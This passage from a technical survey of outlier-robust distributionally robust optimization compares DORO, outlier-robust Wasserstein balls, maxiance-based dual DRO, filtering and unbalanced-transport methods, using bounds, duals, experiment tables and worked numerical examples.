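If higher moments of the loss are also bounded, the exponent of ε rises from ½ towards 1. Zhai and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a better exponent. However, the constants are large. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the bound is about 2s, which is not far below s/√β, or 3.2s, the most that the average of the largest tenth of the losses can ever be.

The guarantee also applies only to the exact minimiser of the DORO risk, and Li and colleagues note that the algorithm has not been shown to find it. In their counterexample, the task is to estimate a mean in d dimensions. The clean data are standard normal around zero, and the outliers all sit at one point at distance √d from zero. With d = 400 and ε = 0.1, the outliers are 20 units from zero and the mean of the contaminated data is 2 units from zero. The squared distance from that mean is 324 to the outliers but about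 404 to a typical clean point. An algorithm that starts at that mean therefore discards clean points, keeps the outliers and moves slightly farther from zero.

Zhai and colleagues ran their main experiments on COMPAS, CelebA (photographs of celebrities) and CivilComments (online comments). The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA and toxic comments in CivilComments. The table gives the accuracy in the worst-off group, in percent.

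| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| Average of the largest losses | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| The same with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ²-divergence | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| The same with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO raised every worst-group figure, although the 95% confidence intervals with and without DORO overlap for both methods on CivilComments and for the χ² method on CelebA. It also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of overall accuracy between training rounds fell from 11.5 to 4.0 percentage points for the average of the largest losses, and from 8.9 to 1.6 for the χ² method. Ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.7 points.

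These results depend on group labels, which the method was designed to do without. Zhai and colleagues used the labels to choose ε, β and the final model by the accuracy of the worst-off group. They tried several ways of selecting a model without labels and found none satisfactory.

Discarding large losses can also remove the people the method is meant to protect. The smallest group in CelebA is about 0.8% of the training data, and some experiments discarded 1%, enough to remove the whole group if its members have the largest losses. With β fixed at 0.2, worst-group accuracy was highest at ε = 0.005 and fell when ε was too large.

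There is similar evidence for models that predict survival times. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) simulated two groups with different coefficients and added outliers that followed a third set. A divergence-based worst-case method fluctuated widely during training, as did the paper's own method without an allowance for outliers. With a 5% allowance, the paper's method was steadier and ranked about 70% of comparable pairs correctly in the worst-off group.

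### Penalising differences between losses

Dual DRO keeps all the data and changes the penalty. At small radii, divergence-based methods penalise the standard deviation of the losses, which a few extreme losses can dominate. Jin, Laeven and Lam, in *A New Distributionally Robust Optimization Model Based on Maxiance Regularization*, replace the standard deviation with the maxiance, which is half the expected absolute difference between two independent draws. In one of their examples, losses are uniform between 5 and 7, except that 5% of them are raised by 25. In a sample of 1,000, the standard deviation was 5.96 and the maxiance 1.70. For losses spread uniformly from 1.85 to 12.85, the standard deviation was 3.2 and the maxiance 1.85, so the two measures rank the variability of these losses in opposite order.

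The method sorts the positive losses x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ and works with the gaps Δxᵢ between neighbours, starting from x₀ = 0. Let Fᵢ be the share of losses from the i-th upwards, so that the average loss is the sum of FᵢΔxᵢ. Instead of changing the probabilities, dual DRO changes the gaps. It minimises, over new gaps Δyᵢ ≥ 0,

sum of FᵢΔyᵢ + (1/c) × sum of Δxᵢφ(Δyᵢ/Δxᵢ),

where c > 0 sets how cheap changes are. Each gap can be treated separately. For the Kullback–Leibler function φ, the best choice multiplies gap i by e^(−cFᵢ), which shrinks the lowest gaps most because they have the largest Fᵢ. After rescaling, the minimum is the sum of h(Fᵢ)Δxᵢ, with

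h(F) = (1 − e^(−cF))/(1 − e^(−c)).

For small c, this is approximately the average loss plus c/2 times the maxiance. It is also a weighted average of the losses, with weights that depend only on their rank. For five observations and c = 1, the weights are 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.13, from the largest loss to the smallest.

Dual DRO therefore still gives extra weight to the largest losses. Under squared loss with c = 1, it moves the estimate for the sample from 5 to 6.18. The slipped decimal point raises that estimate to 517, compared with 361.4 for the plain mean. Dual DRO depends less on extreme losses than a standard-deviation penalty does, but it is not robust in Huber's sense.

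To compute the estimate, Jin and colleagues approximate h with K linear pieces. If the loss is convex in θ, the result is a convex program whose number of constraints grows in proportion to nK. Approximating h from below and from above gives lower and upper bounds on the optimal value, and using more pieces narrows the gap between them. They also prove that with c of order 1/√n, the optimal value differs from the true minimum expected loss by order 1/√n, as for divergence-based methods. This guarantee assumes that the data come from the distribution of interest, so it does not cover contamination.

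Their first experiment divides a budget between two assets. The better one has an expected loss of 8.3, which includes a 5% chance of an extra loss of 26, and the other has an expected loss of 8.4. With 1,000 observations, the average share in the better asset was 0.75 with dual DRO, 0.63 when minimising the average loss and 0.45 with a Kullback–Leibler ball. The rare losses are genuine, so the experiment tests how the methods respond to heavy tails rather than to false data.

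The second experiment does include false data. The task is to estimate a median of zero from 1,000 values that are almost all −1 or 1, in nearly equal numbers. Jin and colleagues counted how many of 100 estimates fell within 0.01 of zero, first with clean data and then after increasing about 0.9% of the values by 300.

| Method | Clean data | With false values |
|---|---|---|
| Minimising the average loss | 26 | 22 |
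| Kullback–Leibler ball | 50 | 22 |
| Dual DRO | 86 | 84 |

Every forecast between −1 and 1 has nearly the same average absolute error here, so small imbalances in the sample determine the ordinary estimate. A forecast of zero makes almost all the errors equal 1, so a penalty on the spread of the errors favours it. The false values inflate the standard deviation so much that the Kullback–Leibler ball loses this advantage, but they affect the maxiance less.

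The experiment uses absolute loss, which by itself limits the influence of a false value. On the five observations, dual DRO with absolute loss and c = 1 gives the median, 2, both before and after the decimal point slips. The 18 has the largest loss, but its weight of 0.29 is too small to move the estimate.

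## Outliers in the training data and a shift at deployment

DORO allows for outliers in the training data and for different weights on the observations at deployment. Often the values change as well, for example because a new instrument reads slightly higher than the old one. In that case, a fraction ε of the training data may be arbitrary, and the data at deployment may also come from any distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the clean one. If the clean values are 0, 1, 2, 4 and 18, the recorded values might be 0, 1, 2, 4 and 1,800, and the values at deployment 1, 2, 3, 5 and 19.

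### A ball that ignores part of the mass

The slipped decimal point again makes an ordinary type-1 ball useless, because its radius would have to be 357. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) instead measures distance after ignoring a fraction ε of the mass. The distance between the sample and a distribution Q is then the smallest Wasserstein distance from Q to any distribution within total variation ε of the sample. With ε = 0.2, changing the 1,800 to 19 adds nothing to the distance. The other four values each move by 1, so the distance is 0.8.

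Nietert and colleagues describe both the outliers and the small shifts as damage to the training data. The same ball works when the shifts happen at deployment, because shifting a distribution and then corrupting it gives the same set of distributions as doing the two in the opposite order.

As with a total variation ball, the adversary could use the free fraction to make the risk of any unbounded loss infinite. To prevent this, Nietert and colleagues keep only those distributions in the ball that have limited spread, such as a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction.

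If the adversary places a fraction ε of the mass at distance t from the centre, the variance rises by about εt², so the limit on variance keeps t to at most about σ/√ε. When the loss has slope at most L, as the Huber and pinball losses do, this remote mass adds at most about ε × L × σ/√ε = Lσ√ε to the risk. This bound goes to zero with ε, so rare outliers have a small effect on the worst-case risk. Under squared loss, the same mass at the maximum distance adds about ε × σ²/ε = σ², however small ε is.

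### The excess-risk bound

The excess risk of a fitted model is its expected loss minus that of the best model, both under the distribution at deployment. For type-1 distance, Nietert and colleagues prove that it is at most

L⋆ × (cr + 2T).

Here L⋆ is the steepest slope of the best model's loss as a function of the data, and c is close to 2 when ε is small. T, the resilience of the permitted distributions, is the farthest any of them can move in Wasserstein distance when it loses a fraction 2ε of its mass and the rest is rescaled.

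The proof starts with the deployment distribution P, which lies in the ball. The fitted model's expected loss under P is therefore at most its worst-case risk, which is at most the best model's worst-case risk because the fitted model minimises worst-case risk. Take any other distribution Q in the ball. Both P and Q are within r of the sample after ignoring a fraction ε, so they are within 2r of each other after ignoring 2ε. Because both have limited spread, the ignored mass cannot be very far away, so the ordinary distance between P and Q is at most cr + 2T. The best model's expected loss under Q differs from its expected loss under P by at most L⋆(cr + 2T).

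The bound depends on the slope of only the best model's loss, whereas DORO's guarantee assumes bounded moments for the losses of all the models. The term with r comes from the shift and the term with T from the outliers. For data with d dimensions and a standard deviation of at most 1 in every direction, T is of order √(dε). If the tails are as light as those of a normal distribution, this improves to ε√(d + log(1/ε)). With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the two rates are 1 and 0.10, ignoring constants.

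In one dimension with σ = 1, the explicit bound on 2T is 1.15 for 1% outliers and 4.47 for 10%, so the guarantee allows an excess risk of up to several standard deviations per unit of slope. The type-2 distance gives a worse bound for rare outliers, because its outlier term is of order √d for every ε.

No method can improve on the order L(r + √(dε)) in general. To prove this, Nietert and colleagues construct a clean distribution with most of its mass at zero and a fraction ε far out on one of two planes. The best model depends on which plane it is. The adversary replaces the distant points with zeros, so the statistician sees only zeros and cannot tell which model is best.

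Regression is easier because the loss depends on the data only through the residual, a single linear combination of the data. When the best model's loss depends on k linear combinations, √(dε) becomes √(kε). Regression has k = 1, so its outlier term no longer depends on the dimension d. The computationally tractable version achieves this only when the adversary adds false observations without deleting true ones.

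With a finite sample, the radius r must also cover the distance between the clean distribution and a clean sample from it. For d ≥ 3, this distance is of order √d × n^(−1/d), the same slow rate in n as for an ordinary ball. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* also proves a version in which the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, but it uses type-2 distance and keeps the √d term for outliers.

### Prices for distance and spread

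Distributions with limited variance do not form a convex set, because a mixture of two with distant centres can have a larger variance than either. Nietert and colleagues therefore fix a centre z₀ and limit the average squared distance from it to σ². Their z₀ is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest thirds of the mass in each coordinate. For the sample 0, 1, 2, 4, 18, z₀ is 2.2 with or without the slipped decimal point. They also simplify the adversary's moves to deleting up to a fraction ε of the sample, rescaling the rest and then moving it.

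The dual has a price λ for transport, a price λ₀ for distance from the centre, and a threshold η. The potential function now contains both prices:

φ(z) = sup over z′ of [ℓ(z′) − λ₀‖z′ − z₀‖² − λ‖z′ − z‖^p].

The dual problem is to minimise, over λ₀ ≥ 0, λ ≥ 0 and η,

λ₀σ² + λr^p + η + average of max(φ(zᵢ) − η, 0)/(1 − ε).

At the best η, the last two terms equal the average of the largest 1 − ε share of the potentials, because the adversary deletes the observations with the lowest potentials. When λ₀ is positive, a remote outlier has a low potential because it incurs a penalty for distance from the centre if it stays in place and a transport penalty if it is moved back. The limit on the spread therefore makes the adversary delete the outlier, whereas without that limit it deletes the observation that fits best.

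The table shows the resulting estimates for squared loss with ε = 0.2 and r = 0.

| Limit σ | Estimate from 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 | Estimate if 18 becomes 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.87 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.03 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 5.25 | 1.78 |
| none | 5.25 | 450.75 |

With σ = 8, the 18 counts as a plausible value and the estimate moves towards it, but the 1,800 still has almost no influence. With no limit on σ, the slip distorts the estimate more than it distorts the plain mean, which rises to 361.4. Huber loss with δ = 3 protects the estimate even without that limit, giving 2.67 in both columns, although the reported risk is much larger after the slip.

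If the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, the dual becomes a finite convex program. The pinball loss meets this condition because it is the maximum of two lines. The Huber loss is the maximum of infinitely many lines, one for each slope between −δ and δ, but finitely many of them approximate it well enough. With slopes spaced h apart, the error is at most h²/8, so for δ = 3, 31 lines with a spacing of 0.2 keep it to at most 0.005. Each pair of an observation and a line adds constraints, which makes the program slow to solve for large samples. The program's dual gives a worst-case distribution, in which each observation's mass moves to at most one point per line.

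Nietert and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with absolute loss, nine inputs and r = ε = 0.1. The clean labels follow a plane exactly, with coefficients β of length 1. In the training data, 90% of the labels are 0.1 too high. The other 10% of observations are outliers, with inputs eight times as large as usual and labels on a plane with coefficients −8β. Each observation influences the fit in proportion to the size of its input, so the outliers have a total influence of about 0.8, against 0.9 for the rest. With absolute loss alone, this is only just too little for the outliers to dominate the fit in a large sample, and in a small sample their influence can exceed that of the rest by chance.

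They averaged 20 runs at each sample size from 10 to 100 and assumed a contaminated fraction of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. The excess risk was low when the assumed fraction was at least the true one, as the theory predicts, so doubling the assumed fraction did little harm. Another test used 20 observations, false inputs 100 times as large as usual and up to 40 dimensions. It illustrated the benefit of limiting the spread in each direction separately. This limit suits regression because the residual depends on only one direction.

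### Removing the outliers from the pull

Li and colleagues handle the outliers and the deployment shift separately. They consider convex losses with slope at most L in the prediction, and a type-1 ball around the clean distribution in which only the inputs can move. The worst-case risk is again the expected loss under the clean distribution plus rL‖β‖∗. The penalty does not depend on the data, so outliers can distort only the estimate of the expected loss.

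To minimise that loss, they write it as a maximum over slopes uᵢ, one for each observation. The clean data affect the coefficients only through the average of the products uᵢxᵢ, where xᵢ is the vector of inputs. In the earlier example with a false observation at (20, −20), Huber loss with δ = 2 has slopes 0, 0, 0, 0 and −2 at the true line, so the products are 0, 0, 0, 0 and −40. Their average, −8, pulls the fitted slope away from its true value of 1. An estimate of the average that discards the outlying product would leave the fitted slope at 1.

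Choosing which products to discard is harder in many dimensions. A fraction ε of outliers at distance t shifts the mean by εt and adds about εt² to the variance in their direction, so outliers that shift the mean far also inflate the variance. Li and colleagues use a filter that finds the direction of largest variance, reduces the weights of the points that deviate most along it, and repeats until the total weight has fallen by 2ε. In their counterexample to DORO, 10% of the data lies at one point 20 units away, and the variance is about 37 in the direction of the outliers and 0.9 in every other direction. The filter therefore removes the outliers, while DORO discards clean observations.

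Each round of the full algorithm has four steps:

1. Extrapolate each slope uᵢ from its last two values.
2. Apply the filter to the products uᵢxᵢ to estimate their clean average.
3. Update the coefficients with this estimate and the penalty, staying close to the previous coefficients.
4. Update each slope uᵢ from observation i alone.

The output is a weighted average of the coefficients from all rounds. The fourth step uses the raw data, including false values, but a false observation can corrupt only its own slope, so the share of bad products stays the same from round to round. The proof compares the algorithm with a hypothetical run on clean data and shows that both can produce the same coefficients.

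The filter works only if the clean products have limited variance. The Huber and pinball losses ensure this because their bounded slopes keep every extrapolated uᵢ between −3L and 3L. They also keep the worst-case risk over a type-1 ball finite. Under squared loss that risk is infinite, and the slopes are the residuals, which are unbounded.

Suppose the inputs have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction. With high probability, the fitted model's worst-case risk then exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most a constant times

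Lσ√ε × ‖β⋆‖,

where β⋆ is the vector of best coefficients. The labels can be anything. The number of observations required is of order d log d/ε, multiplied by the square of an upper limit on ‖β⋆‖. The error itself does not grow with the dimension, and it does not depend on r because the penalty for the shift is known exactly.

Dalalyan and Thompson had shown that the error of Huber regression is nearly proportional to ε when only labels can be false and the inputs are Gaussian. The slower rate √ε comes from also allowing false inputs and assuming only bounded variance.

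Li and colleagues argue that the ball of Nietert and colleagues suits outliers at deployment better than outliers in training. As r goes to zero and σ to infinity, the computable version of the worst-case risk becomes the average of the largest 1 − ε share of the losses, as in the last row of the table above. This objection is sound when nothing is known about the spread of the clean data. Li and colleagues also show that the worst-case squared loss is infinite for a type-1 ball, but they leave out the limit on the spread, which Nietert and colleagues include in the definition and which keeps the risk finite.

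### Filtering the sample once

A simpler method is to clean the sample once and centre an ordinary ball on what remains. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* examines this method on training data that contain both outliers and small movements of average size r. In d dimensions, the type-1 distance from the data left by a standard filter to the clean distribution can be of order √d × r + √(dε). With 100 dimensions, the small movements can therefore count ten times as much as they do with the combined ball.

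Xu, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Wasserstein Filtering*, propose a different filter for data with outliers. Reasoning that removing an outlier changes the distribution most, they keep the subset of a given size whose distribution is farthest from that of the whole sample. Removing the 18 from 0, 1, 2, 4, 18 moves the distribution by 3.25, while removing any other value moves it by at most 1.25. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so they use approximations.

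They prove that the filter is minimax optimal under limited variance if the false values are either well separated from the clean data or too close to distinguish from them. The filter does not require the covariance of the clean data, and any model can use the cleaned sample. But the filter takes the contaminated fraction as an input, and it would remove the 18 whether or not the value is genuine.

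### A soft penalty for reweighting

The adversary of Nietert and colleagues can delete a fraction ε of the sample at no charge and nothing more. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replace this hard limit with a gradual charge. The adversary may reweight the sample at a price of β per unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence and then move the mass at the usual transport cost. For a fixed price λ on the total, the worst-case value is

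λβ × log of the average of exp(φ(zᵢ)/(λβ)),

where φ(z) is the supremum over z′ of ℓ(z′) − h(z′) minus λ times the cost of moving z to z′.

The exponential appears because the adversary's best reply multiplies the weight of each observation by exp(φ(zᵢ)/(λβ)). This favours large losses, so the soft penalty by itself would give outliers more weight. The function h, which represents prior knowledge, corrects for this and should be large at points that look like outliers. One of the choices Wang and colleagues suggest for h is the distance from an estimate of the centre of the clean data.

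For absolute loss, an h that grows only as fast as the loss does too little to reduce the weight of outliers. Take θ = 2, a centre of 2.2 and λβ = 10, and suppose that transport is penalised so heavily that no data points are moved. If h is the distance from 2.2, it almost cancels the loss, and the outlier at 18 keeps about a fifth of the total weight. If h is the squared distance, the outlier's weight falls by a factor of more than ten billion, while the other four values keep between 75% and 100% of theirs. For losses with bounded slope, h must therefore grow faster than the loss.

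Gradual weights make the method less sensitive to a wrong guess about the number of outliers. The method is also faster on large samples, because it uses stochastic gradient steps instead of solving a convex program that grows with the data. The duality theorem for a fixed λ needs few assumptions. For a fixed radius, it requires ℓ − h to be differentiable and concave in the data. The Huber loss can satisfy this if h is curved enough, but the pinball loss cannot because it has a corner.

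Wang and colleagues report that their method resists outliers in regression and classification better than earlier methods and takes less computation. In one of their tests, leaving out h made the method perform worse than ordinary Wasserstein DRO. Li and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues do not bound the estimation error.

### Limiting the change in the losses

A transport ball restricts the whole distribution, although the statistician cares only about expected losses. Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, use the losses themselves as test functions. Their ambiguity set contains every distribution Q that satisfies

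E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)] ≤ reference average of ℓ(θ, Z) + e, for every permitted θ,

and whose average squared size is at most Ω. The radius e is in units of loss. There is no limit on how far a loss may fall, because the adversary has no use for lower losses.

The statistical advantage is that the radius only has to cover the errors in the estimated losses, not the distance to the whole clean distribution. For a clean sample of size n, it can therefore shrink like 1/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. The same construction works for heavy-tailed, dependent or incomplete data whenever there is a suitable error bound for the estimated losses.

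By definition, the worst-case risk of a model is at most its reference average plus e. If the adversary can reach this limit for every model, the set only adds a constant to the risk, so it does not change the fit. This happens when estimating a centre with absolute loss and e = 1, as it did with a type-1 ball of radius 1. If Ω is at least 110, the adversary can again move the 18 to 23, and the best forecast is still the median.

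Resistance to outliers must then come from the loss or from the reference averages. Fang and colleagues extend their guarantees to outlier-corrupted data, given an error bound for the estimated losses. If the adversary controls a fixed fraction of the data, part of this error remains however large the sample is, so the radius cannot shrink to zero. In experiments that include regression with outliers, they report strong performance on new data compared with existing methods.

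The set does not separate outliers in the training data from a shift at deployment. To allow for the shift, the user must add to e the largest increase in expected loss that it could cause. For a type-1 shift of size r, this increase is r times the steepest slope among the permitted losses. That slope is finite for the Huber and pinball losses when the coefficients are bounded.

### What the user must know

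| Method | Inputs the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Nietert and colleagues | r, and either ε or σ |
| Li and colleagues | r, ε, σ and an upper limit on the size of the coefficients |
| Wang and colleagues | λ, β and the function h |
| Fang and colleagues | e and Ω |

A method cannot learn from the training data how large a later shift will be. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* proves this with the loss z/θ + θ, where z is the data value and the method chooses θ > 0. Suppose every training value is zero and the method chooses θ = 1. If the value at deployment is 100, the loss is 101, while θ = 10 would have given a loss of 20. Whatever θ the method chooses, a large enough shift makes it arbitrarily worse than the best choice. A radius that covers only sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, but Li and colleagues emphasise that the radius for a lasting shift should not.

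The user must know at least one of ε and σ, because it may be impossible to tell from the data whether extreme values are outliers or part of a wide spread. If a tenth of the values lie 10 units from the rest, the data may contain no outliers and have a standard deviation of about 3, or they may contain 10% outliers and the clean distribution may have a much smaller standard deviation. When ε is known, Nietert and colleagues start with a small σ and double it until some distribution satisfies all the constraints. For the sample with the slipped decimal point, with ε = 0.2 and r = 0, doubling σ from 1 stops at 2, and the estimate is 1.75.

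If the assumed outlier fraction ε is too high, the guarantee still holds but is weaker. The outlier term grows like √ε, so doubling the assumed fraction raises it by about 40% when ε is small. Assuming too low a fraction can ruin the estimate. With ε = 0.1 for the same sample, at least a ninth of the mass has to stay at 1,800. No σ below about 600 is then feasible, so the doubling of σ stops at 1,024, and the estimate under squared loss is 401.
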